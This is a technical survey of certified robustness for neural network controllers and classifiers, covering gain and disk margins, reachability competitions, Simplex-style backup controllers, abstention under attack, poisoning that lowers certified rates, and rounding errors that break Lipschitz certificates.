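Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, showed how much harm small errors can do when they occur in a particular order. They trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then added an error of at most 0.07 degrees to each reading of the pole's angle. In a million steps with random errors, the pole never tilted more than 0.073 degrees.

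They then chose the sign of each error deliberately. In a linear loop, the effects of separate errors add up, and each effect rises and falls in a known pattern. An attacker can therefore pick signs that make all the effects push the same way at a chosen moment. With 2,500 errors chosen this way, the tilt reached 0.44 degrees, six times the maximum under random errors, although no single error was larger than before.

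Ordinary testing can also miss failures that develop slowly. In one study, many of the trained controllers earned a perfect score in the training environment but became unstable when the simulation ran for longer.

### Gain bounds

A gain bound limits how much a signal can grow on each trip around the loop. Suppose a system's position x starts at zero and follows x⁺ = 0.5x + u, where u is the command. The sensor reads y = x + w, with an error w of at most 0.1. A command of 1 adds 1 to the position at the next step, 0.5 at the step after that, then 0.25, and so on. Commands no larger than U therefore keep the position within (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)U = 2U, so the system's gain is 2.

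If the command is never more than γ times the reading, the largest reading Y satisfies

Y ≤ 0.1 + 2γY, and so Y ≤ 0.1/(1 − 2γ) when 2γ < 1.

With γ = 0.4, for example, no reading exceeds 0.5. The small-gain condition requires the product of the two gains to be less than 1. For a controller that commands zero when the reading is zero, a Lipschitz constant can serve as γ.

With γ = 0.6 the product is 1.2, and the condition gives no guarantee. But if the command can never exceed 0.3, the position stays within 0.6 and the reading within 0.7, whatever γ is. The small-gain calculation misses this bound because it assumes the controller responds to large readings as sharply as to small ones.

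Wang and colleagues therefore bound the controller's output directly. In this example, their theorem asks for two numbers Y and U such that:

1. every reading up to Y produces a command of at most U;
2. 0.1 + 2U ≤ Y.

No reading can then exceed Y, because the first one to do so would have to follow a series of commands larger than U. A neural network verifier checks the first condition. To find Y, the algorithm starts from zero, computes the largest command that readings of that size can cause, and then computes the largest reading those commands can cause. Repeating these steps here raises Y from 0.1 to 0.22, 0.364, 0.537 and 0.7, where it stops growing.

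These conditions provably hold whenever the small-gain conditions do. The theorem also covers controllers whose output jumps, such as those that round each command to a few fixed levels, and which therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The theorem guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it approaches the target. If the example's controller commands +0.6y up to its limit of 0.3, the slightest push sends the position to 0.6 or −0.6, even with a perfect sensor. Wang and colleagues argue that this distinction matters little under persistent errors, because the state never settles exactly at the target. Their argument is reasonable when the proven bound is much smaller than the deviation the system can tolerate.

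Both calculations require a system that is stable without control, and a pole on a cart isn't. The solution is to split the network's command into a linear part, which stabilises the pole, and a remainder. The pole with this linear feedback then serves as the system in the theorem, and the remainder serves as the controller.

On the cart and pole, the small-gain condition certified sensor errors of at most 0.014 degrees, however much tilt the designer was willing to accept. With an allowed tilt of 0.7 degrees, the direct bound certified errors of up to 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as large. The true gap may be larger, because the small-gain condition used a Lipschitz constant that was estimated by sampling and may have been too low. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the deliberate attack produced almost as much tilt as the bound allowed, so the bound is close to exact in that range.

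These proofs concern a linear approximation of the cart and pole. Wang and colleagues also learned a model from 100 short simulated runs and certified nearly the same error size. But they estimated the learned model's error by resampling the data, so that guarantee holds only if the estimate is large enough.

### Bounding a camera network over every image

A gain bound needs a limit on how strongly the network responds, and for a network that reads camera images, that limit must cover thousands of input values. Katz and colleagues' global property provides such a limit by bounding how much the output can change when no input value changes by more than δ. Their encoding uses two copies of the network, linked only at the inputs and outputs.

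Wang, Huang and Zhu also link the copies at every hidden neuron, with extra variables for the difference between the two runs. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, each of which can change by up to 0.1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

If the method keeps only the range of each hidden neuron, it bounds h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1.5 in both copies. These bounds allow the output to be 0 in one copy and 1.5 in the other. The extra variables also limit the change in each hidden neuron to at most 0.15, so the output changes by at most 0.3. The true maximum change is 0.2.

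An exact calculation over a large network would take too long, so the method simplifies the problem in two ways. It handles the network in short pieces of a few layers, passing on the range of each neuron and the range of its difference. It also replaces most ReLUs with linear limits. If the difference d at a ReLU's input lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, the difference at its output lies between

l(u − d)/(u − l) and u(d − l)/(u − l).

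Applying these limits to the whole example at once gives a bound of 0.275. The method keeps a few selected ReLUs exact to improve accuracy.

The table shows results for networks that predict fuel consumption (16 to 64 neurons, δ = 0.001) and networks that classify digits (1,416 and 5,824 neurons, δ = 2/255). The known change is the exact maximum for the first two networks and the largest change an attack found for the others.

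| Neurons | Time for the faster exact method | Time with linked copies | Largest known change in output | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 seconds | 1 second | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | 74 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | Over 24 hours | 50 seconds | 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 1,416 | – | 4.8 hours | 0.347 | 0.578 |
| 5,824 | – | 3.5 hours | 0.519 | 1.521 |

The bounds are 32% and 40% too high on the first two networks. On the largest network, the bound is almost three times the largest change found, but nobody knows how much of that gap comes from the method and how much from the attack. The researchers later replaced the solver with bound propagation on a graphics processor, which narrowed such gaps by 9% to 60%.

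Wang and colleagues then used the bound to prove a simulated car safe. The car follows another vehicle, which changes its speed at random within a fixed range. A five-layer network estimates the distance between them from 24 × 48 pixel colour images, and a linear controller sets the car's acceleration from this estimate. The car is safe while the distance is between 0.5 and 1.9 and the car's speed is between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulator's units.

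The proof has three steps:

1. An analysis of the car and controller, without the network, finds an invariant region inside the safe limits. The region exists as long as the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14.
2. The network's largest error on the unperturbed images in the data set is 0.0730.
3. If an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 2/255, the certified bound shows that the estimate changes by at most 0.0568.

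The total error is at most 0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298, which is below 0.14. The global bound lets the researchers treat the whole network as a sensor with limited error and analyze the loop without considering individual images.

The second step is the weak one, because 0.0730 is the largest error on a finite set of images. An unperturbed image with an error above 0.0832, 14% more, would invalidate the argument. The third step covers all possible images, including meaningless ones, and the bound was still small enough to be useful. In simulated attacks at 2/255, the total error always stayed within 0.14. It exceeded 0.14 at 5/255, and the car reached unsafe states at 10/255.

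### Gain and phase tolerance

Aviation regulators already express robustness as gain and phase margins. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the controller's effect can become before the loop loses stability. The phase margin is how far the response can lag before the loop loses stability, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full oscillation. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase change together by a tiny amount.

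A disk margin covers combined changes. A complex number can describe both at once, since its length scales a signal and its angle shifts it in time. In the symmetric case, the loop must stay stable when the command is multiplied by any factor of the form

(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is a complex number with |δ| < α.

Real values of δ change only the gain, by a factor of between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). Imaginary values change only the phase, by up to 2·arctan(α/2). With α = 0.353, the controller's effect can fall to 70% or rise to 143% of its normal strength (about 3 decibels either way), or the phase can shift by 20 degrees. For a signal that oscillates once per second, a 20-degree shift is a delay of 0.056 seconds.

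To certify a network controller, Junnarkar and colleagues use the fact that the output of a ReLU or tanh neuron always lies between zero and its input. They replace each neuron with this condition and look for a single quadratic Lyapunov function. It must decrease for every function that satisfies the condition and every disturbance in a generalised version of the disk, which also includes nonlinear and time-varying effects. For a linear system, the resulting guarantee holds at every state. Training alternates between a step that improves the reward and a step that moves the network to a nearby one with the required margin.

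The test used a cart carrying a flexible rod. Two networks without a margin requirement earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000. The network with the certified margin earned about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin earned about 1,500. The guarantee therefore reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still earned much more than the linear controller.

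The certificate applies to a simpler system than the simulated one. Its model has a rigid rod and no limit on the force, while the simulated rod bends and the force can't exceed 20 newtons. A margin is meant to cover such differences, but nobody proved that these differences fall within the disk.

### Regions of attraction with a fixed disturbance set

For nonlinear systems, engineers usually have to accept a guarantee over part of the state space. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, by Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), looks for the starting states from which the system reaches its target without breaking any safety limit, for every sequence of disturbances from a fixed set. The method trains a network V as a Lyapunov function and proves a region in stages:

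1. A standard calculation finds a small ellipse around the target from which the system always converges.
2. A verifier enlarges the ellipse for as long as the ellipse's own Lyapunov function decreases under every allowed disturbance.
3. The verifier finds two levels of V. Below the lower level, every state lies inside the ellipse, and one step can't take V above the upper level. Between the levels, V falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, and the state is safe.

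Any state below the upper level then enters the ellipse after a limited number of steps.

One of their examples is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much the disturbance shrinks the region of attraction. The state is a point in the plane, and each step multiplies it by cos(s) − w·s, where s is the squared distance from the target and w is the uncertain disturbance. The state approaches the target as long as this factor is between −1 and 1. Ignoring the example's safety limit, the region of attraction is a disc with radius 1.01 if w is always 1.5. If w can vary between 1 and 2, the radius falls to 0.91 and the disc's area is 18% smaller.

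The disturbance can greatly affect what a verifier can prove. Serry and colleagues trained networks with and without the disturbance on three systems. When verification left out the disturbance, the networks trained without it gave the largest regions. When verification included it, those networks gave no certified region for two of the systems, a power network with uncertain damping and a rod with an uncertain pivot position. The networks trained with the disturbance then gave the largest regions on all three systems, and verification took 20 to 43 seconds. The enlarged ellipses also remained valid in every case. A Lyapunov function that barely decreases without a disturbance may stop decreasing with one, so designers need to include the disturbance from the start.

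### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. In each control period, it bounds the commands the network could give for the current set, then bounds where those commands could take the system. Overestimating either bound makes the next set larger, so the error can grow at every step. The result covers a fixed length of time, unlike an invariant region.

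*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), describes this year's friendly competition for such tools. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach each attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks. "Refuted" means that a tool found a real violation.

| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | Proved by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
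| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | Proved in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved in 0.6 to 4 seconds |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved in 3 to 7 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | Proved for both controllers |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and by CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Aircraft avoiding another vertically | 3 | Proved for slow initial descents, refuted for fast ones |
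| Double pendulum | 4 | Proved for one controller, refuted for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | Refuted in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Unsolved for the full starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unsolved |

The number of state variables does not predict which problems are hard. The quadrotor has 12, but six of them start at exactly zero. The pole on a cart has four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the overestimate can grow over 500 steps. CORA verified this benchmark only after cutting each side of the starting box to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume.

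The docking benchmark sets a speed limit that depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit. The starting set also leaves little room for overestimates, because at its nearest corner the spacecraft can start at a speed of 0.396 when the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when the largest starting speeds were halved.

Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make these proofs much faster. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, CORA took 412 seconds with the standard controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets.

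### Certifying the total reward against an adaptive attacker

Smoothing a whole run at once, by adding noise to every observation, is called policy smoothing. It needs no analysis of the network or the system it controls. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, a share p of noisy episodes reach a target score, and the attacker can choose a perturbation δₜ at each of H steps, with a total budget B:

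√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_H‖²) ≤ B.

The guaranteed share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), the earlier formula with B in place of ε√H. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and B = 0.05, the share is 78%, whether the attacker uses the whole budget at once or spreads it over a thousand steps. If scores are non-negative whole numbers, adding the guaranteed shares for each possible score above zero gives a lower bound on the average score.

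The formula looks like ordinary smoothing applied to one long input made of all the observations. But ordinary smoothing assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbation before the noise is drawn. During an episode, an attacker can watch how the noise has affected the system so far and choose the next perturbation accordingly. The bound still holds, which can be shown by working backwards from the last step:

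1. Before the last step, suppose the controller would succeed with probability q without further attack, and the attacker has budget b left. The attacker must choose the last perturbation before seeing the last noise, so ordinary smoothing applies. The chance of success is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − b/σ).
2. One step earlier, the attacker has budget B, spends a, and keeps b = √(B² − a²). The noise at this step determines q. The loss at the last step is the same as if one extra Gaussian number had to stay below a threshold set by q, and the attacker had shifted that number by b.
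3. Together, the two steps are equivalent to a fixed shift of a in one direction and b in a perpendicular direction. The length of that shift is √(a² + b²) = B, so ordinary smoothing gives the bound for both steps together.

Repeating this argument covers the whole episode, so an adaptive attacker can't push the score below the bound that holds for a fixed perturbation of the same total size.

The guarantee applies only to the controller with noise added, as with other forms of smoothing. A small sensor error that never stops will eventually add up to more than any total budget. Wang, Weng and Daniel's bound handles that case.

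### What a uniform guarantee leaves out

"Uniform" here means uniform over the region the verifier checked and for the system as the designers modelled it. The choice of model can change the result, as it did for the single pendulum in the ARCH competition. Three tools analysed a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the property. The fourth, immrax, analysed a controller that responds continuously and found a violation with the same network and pendulum.

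The number of state variables also limits verification. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, verified regions of attraction without disturbances. Systems with two state variables took 3 to 4 seconds each, but a pole on a cart, which has four, took 21 hours. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six, the verifier needed 58 hours to prove only that the state never leaves a certain set. For a full quadrotor, which has 12, the evidence is a simulation of more than a million trajectories, all of which converged.

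More recent methods still focus on small systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) certifies two systems with two variables each, again without disturbances. For a pendulum, the certified area averaged 821 with the best type of network, compared with 324 with a simple quadratic function. For a vehicle following a path, the quadratic function did better, with an area of 56 compared with 24 for the network.

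Ledesma Martin and Pauli's results also suggest that a uniform limit on a network's rate of change can make the certified region larger. Their Lyapunov function contains a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Lowering that constant from 16 to 1 increased the certified area for the pendulum from 232 to 1,511, because the region became rounder and filled more of the space the verifier had checked. They ran this comparison with a single random seed and warn that too strict a limit can make training fail.

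Designing for the worst case may add protection that is never needed. The designer must allow for a tilt of at least 0.44 degrees even if the pole's angle sensor has only random errors, which produced a tilt of no more than 0.073 degrees over a million steps. Allowing for the larger tilt may mean a slower cart or a more expensive sensor. These drawbacks are easier to justify if someone could manipulate the sensor, or if vibration could produce errors at the pole's natural rhythm.

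## What happens when an input cannot be certified

A system that certifies each input at run time needs a fallback for the inputs it can't certify. The fallback may be a person, a slower check, a simpler model or, in a control loop, a backup controller. An attacker who can't change a label can often still stop the system from certifying it, so the fallback can be needed far more often than in tests on clean inputs.

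### Why a guaranteed answer needs twice the radius

Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the system answers only if it can certify radius ε at the input it receives. This rule stops the attacker from changing the label, but the clean input may pass the check while the attacked version fails it. To ensure that the attacker cannot force the system to abstain, the clean input needs a certified radius of 2ε.

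A Lipschitz radius r is the score gap divided by the fastest rate at which the gap can close, so it falls by at most as much as the input moves:

r(attacked input) ≥ r(clean input) − ε.

The right-hand side is at least ε whenever the clean radius is at least 2ε.

Suppose ε is 0.25. A clean input with radius 0.3 passes the check, but an attack can reduce its radius to 0.05, and the system then abstains. A clean input with radius 0.6 keeps a radius of at least 0.35, so the system still answers. If 0.3 is the true margin and not just a lower bound, the attacker can always force the system to abstain by moving the input 0.25 straight towards the nearest input with another label, which leaves a margin of 0.05.

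An ordinary classifier that always answers would have given the first input the same label under every such attack. The certifying system abstains because it has only the attacked input, which could also have been made from an input on the other side of the boundary.

Checking a smaller radius makes abstentions harder to force. By the midpoint proof, a check at ε/2 still prevents conflicting answers to inputs within ε of each other, and the clean input needs a radius of only 1.5ε to ensure that the system doesn't refuse the attacked version. But if the system refuses the clean input, the attacked version can now get a different label from the classifier's label for the clean input.

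The certified accuracy of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network falls by 13.1 percentage points when the radius doubles from 36/255 to 72/255, so an attacker limited to 36/255 might force abstentions on that share of images. The drop can be much larger for networks without robustness training. On such networks, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, certified 87.5% of handwritten digits at radius 0.02 and 18.9% at 0.04.

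A system with an incomplete verifier may abstain even when the true margin is large enough. The two-neuron network from the earlier bound propagation example has a margin of 1.25 at (0, 0), which is more than 2ε for ε = 0.5. If an attacker moves the input to (0.5, 0), the margin is still 0.75. But a verifier that bounds each neuron separately certifies a radius of 0.625 at the first point and only 0.375 at the second. The system therefore answers the clean input and abstains on the attacked one, although the label is constant within 0.5 of both.

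### What the option to abstain is worth

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that abstaining gains at most a factor of two in the size of attack a system can handle. Suppose a system labels a clean input correctly and, for every attack up to ε, either gives the right label or abstains. Then a classifier that always answers can be right for every attack up to ε/2:

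1. If the system accepts the received input, the classifier returns its label.
2. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the received input for one that the system accepts, and returns that label.

The search always finds something, because the clean input is within range. Anything it finds is within ε of the clean input, where the system never gives a wrong label. This search would be an ideal fallback, but it takes far too long on a neural network.

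Tramèr uses the result to test claims about detectors of adversarial examples. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, and later attacks broke many of these detectors.

Abstention can help much more when distance doesn't limit the attack. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move a network's internal features any distance, but only along a random direction. A classifier that always answers must divide the feature space among its labels, so at least one label fills no more than half of any very large ball. For inputs of that class, the attacker succeeds almost half the time.

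The alternative answers only when an input's features are within τ of a training example. A random line through those features rarely comes that close to an example of the wrong class. In three dimensions, the chance is about 1 in 200 if the example is 10τ away, and it falls rapidly as the number of dimensions grows.

Enlarging the region where a classifier abstains reduces wrong answers under attack, but it also increases the share of clean inputs without a correct answer. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that both effects always occur if the decision boundaries stay fixed, because the added region contains some attacked inputs and some clean ones. How far to enlarge the region depends on how much harm each abstention does.

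### How much work reaches the fallback

At 1,000 decisions an hour with 70% certified, 300 cases an hour go to the fallback. If a person needs 30 seconds for each, that is 2.5 hours of work every hour. The table gives the load for other certified shares and decision rates:

| Share certified | Cases per hour at 100 decisions per hour | At 1,000 per hour | At 36,000 per hour (ten per second) | Full-time reviewers at 1,000 per hour |
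|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 50 | 1,800 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 30 | 300 | 10,800 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 60 | 600 | 21,600 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 34,200 | 7.9 |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and sends every input it cannot certify to human reviewers. Three reviewers can handle 360 cases an hour, which is enough when 70% of inputs are certified. If that share drops to 60%, 400 cases arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 40 an hour. At ten decisions per second, even a 70% share would require 90 reviewers, so a system that fast needs an automatic fallback.

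Lorenz and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that lower the quality of answers from those that delay or withhold them. Switching to a simpler, more robust model is a fallback of the first kind. If the main model is right 95% of the time and the simpler one 80%, overall accuracy is 90.5% when 70% of inputs are certified and 81% when 5% are. These figures are probably optimistic, because inputs that fail certification tend to be hard for the simpler model too. An app store uses the second kind when it sends suspicious programs to human reviewers, as does a car that stops when it can't identify an obstacle.

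### Tampering that lowers the certified share

The share of inputs that can be certified may be lower in use than in tests before release. Lorenz and colleagues showed that someone who tampers with training can plant a weakness that ordinary tests don't reveal. The network performs normally on clean inputs, but the certifier cannot certify most inputs that carry a small mark. The certificates it does issue are still valid.

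They tested this on handwritten digits and German traffic signs by adding 1% of manipulated examples to the training data:

| Data and training method | Radius | Clean images certified after tampering | Marked images certified without tampering | Marked images certified after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Digits, trained for certification | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
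| Digits, trained for certification | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 0.005 | 38.4% | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| Traffic signs, trained for certification | 0.005 | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |

With the ordinary digit network, 844 of 1,000 marked images would go to the fallback instead of 117. The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because the digit networks trained for certification labelled only 8.8% of marked images correctly, on average over the radii tested. At radius 0.05, a run-time certifier would therefore certify mostly wrong answers, which is worse than abstaining.

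The certified share fell by up to about 85 percentage points when the attacker manipulated only the data, and by 95 points when the attacker controlled the training, as a supplier of finished models could.

Three existing defences helped little. Removing the least active 75% of neurons in one layer and retraining on clean data raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean ones. The other two defences, both detection methods, found nothing. One searches for a mark that sends every input to the same label and the other for unusually large changes in particular scores, but this tampering doesn't favour any one label. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load.

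To limit what tampering can do, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz later computed bounds, in *FullCert* (2024), on every weight that training could produce if an attacker slightly changed the training images. They then check whether all the resulting networks give the right label throughout a ball around a test input. The method covers small changes to existing images but not the added examples in their earlier attack.

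The bounds also widen quickly. Suppose a model predicts w·x, with w = 1 and a target of 2, and an attacker can set x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The gradient of half the squared error is x(wx − 2). If we bound the two factors separately, we get a gradient between −1.21 and −0.81, and a training step of size 0.1 gives a new weight between 1.081 and 1.121. The true range is 1.099 to 1.100, so after one step the computed range is 40 times as wide as the true one.

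*MIBP-Cert* (2024) avoids this looseness by using an optimisation solver to compute exact bounds on the weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also considers attackers who add arbitrary examples, though its certificates may be incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that is sound and complete for standard training. An engineer planning a fallback would still have to turn such results into a limit on the abstention rate.

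### Why a controller needs a backup with its own guarantee

A controller can't abstain, because sending no command also affects the system. If the motor under a balanced pole stops, the pole falls. A backup controller has to take over, and it must be able to recover from every state where this might happen. The backup, rather than the learned controller, therefore needs the uniform guarantee, but it can be much simpler and easier to verify.

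The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified backup and a decision module that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical complement to verification when engineers can't fully verify a learned system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the backup takes over. This set is invariant under the backup, and the learned controller may do anything that keeps the system inside it.

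*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover stops within v²/(2a), so a rover moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop.

The module must switch before the obstacle is 1 metre away, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.05 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate the rover at 2 metres per second squared, the rover could travel 0.1025 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second by the next check. It would then need 1.1025 metres to stop, so the module must switch when the obstacle is closer than 1.205 metres.

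Phan and colleagues list three ways to make this check. The module can shrink the recoverable region by the maximum distance the state can move in one interval, simulate the next step, or compute every state the system could reach by then. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) takes the first approach, with a margin of 0.05 metres for a robot that can move at most that far in one control period.

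The factor of two applies again when the sensor has errors. Suppose the measured distance to the edge of the recoverable region can be off by up to 0.1 metres, and the robot can move up to 0.05 metres between checks. The module must then switch to the backup when the measured distance is below 0.15 metres. Someone who manipulates the sensor could make a true distance of 0.2 metres read as 0.1 metres and force a needless switch. Only a true distance of at least 0.25 metres, twice the sensor error plus one step, rules this out. The backup's guarantee must also cover these sensor errors.

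### Switching on real hardware

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) use a small neural network to control a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. They approximate the backup controller's region of attraction by an ellipsoid and compute an index that is 0 at the target and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching.

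A monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond. Computing and communicating the network's command took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period.

The monitor checks only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because one bad command could move the pendulum out of the recoverable region. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was conservative, and they saw no such failure in their tests.

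*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) includes the prediction. Its delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path and has two backup controllers, one slower and one faster. Before deployment, a program divides the possible position and heading errors into boxes. It keeps a box if every trajectory starting there stays within the limit and reaches a small region where the backup is proven stable. This takes about 100 minutes per backup.

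The program does this separately for different ranges of path curvature. At run time, the module estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the boxes that are safe for every curvature the robot might meet during recovery. It lets the learned controller's command through if the predicted state lies in one of these boxes for at least one backup. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and the control period was 50 milliseconds.

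In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead always kept the robot within 1 metre, even with its steering reversed for three seconds. The real robot was different. The table combines its results on circular paths of three curvatures, with each backup alone and with both:

| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Backup interventions | Times the robot left the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
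|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The model behind the proof leaves out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer prediction compensates for these by making the module switch earlier. Jäger and colleagues chose the length by experiment and did not prove that it suffices. With a neural controller trained to imitate a human driver and a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three outdoor runs. The backup intervened about once per run, for about a second.

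### Checking a stored plan instead of the backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes monitors that use a safe region computed in advance from those that simulate the backup's path while the system runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use run-time checks to avoid verifying the backup controller at all. At each step:

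1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a list of commands that starts with that one and ends in a safe condition, such as standing still.
3. The decision module checks that the whole list is safe for every allowed disturbance. If it is, the module stores the list in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command on the stored list and removes it, unless it is the only one left, in which case the system keeps repeating it.

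If the new list fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old list, which has already passed. The system always has a safe list as long as it starts with one and the module's model is correct. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when the networks flew them without the check, but with it all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

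This replaces a proof about every recoverable state with a proof about one plan at a time. Each plan still needs a smaller uniform guarantee that the system can stay safe indefinitely once the plan ends. A parked car meets this condition easily, and aircraft can meet it by flying in circles that don't intersect. A fixed list of commands can't keep a pole balanced for long, because every small disturbance grows, so the plan has to end in a region where a verified feedback controller can take over.

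## Whether the certified property holds in the deployed system

Most robustness proofs treat the network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers. The deployed program rounds almost every result, so it can violate a guarantee that holds for the function. Sceptics add that even a sound certificate may cover the wrong property, because it shows only that an answer is stable under the kinds of change that the chosen norm measures, not that the answer is right.

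### How rounding breaks a Lipschitz certificate

Many networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000001 apart near 1, but 0.0625 apart near a million. Suppose a program adds 1,000,000 to a score and then subtracts it. Exact arithmetic would return the original score, but single precision returns 0.375 for a score of 0.406 and 0.4375 for a score of 0.407.

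The result jumps by 0.0625 as the score passes 0.40625, however small the change in the score. The exact function has Lipschitz constant 1, but the program has no useful Lipschitz constant. Every network that rounds has such jumps, though they are usually tiny.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether such jumps produce false certificates, using a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions and three networks that classify digits, clothing and small photographs. A search near the decision boundary found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

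An attack on every certified test image found no false certificates at commonly used radii, such as 0.3 for digits. Most images pass the check by a margin larger than the rounding errors of normally trained networks.

Murray then tampered with the weights, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel the change. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the attack refuted 24 of the certificates. Similar tampering produced 204 false certificates for clothing images and 370 for photographs (7.9% of those issued). A dishonest supplier could therefore sell a network for which a verified certifier issues false certificates.

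Most of the competition's leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, also assume exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this assumption with backdoors that depend on the machine, for example on the order in which it adds numbers.

### Adding rounding error to the check

Murray's corrected check certifies an input x at radius ε only if, for every competing class,

observed score gap − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

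where L bounds how fast the exact gap can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The check needs both because the Lipschitz bound holds only for the exact function. The argument moves from the program to the exact function at x, crosses the ball, and returns to the program at the perturbed input.

Suppose the gap is 1.00 and L·ε is 0.90, so the input passes the ordinary check. It still passes, with 0.04 to spare, if E₁ and E₂ are 0.03 each, but fails if they are 0.06 each.

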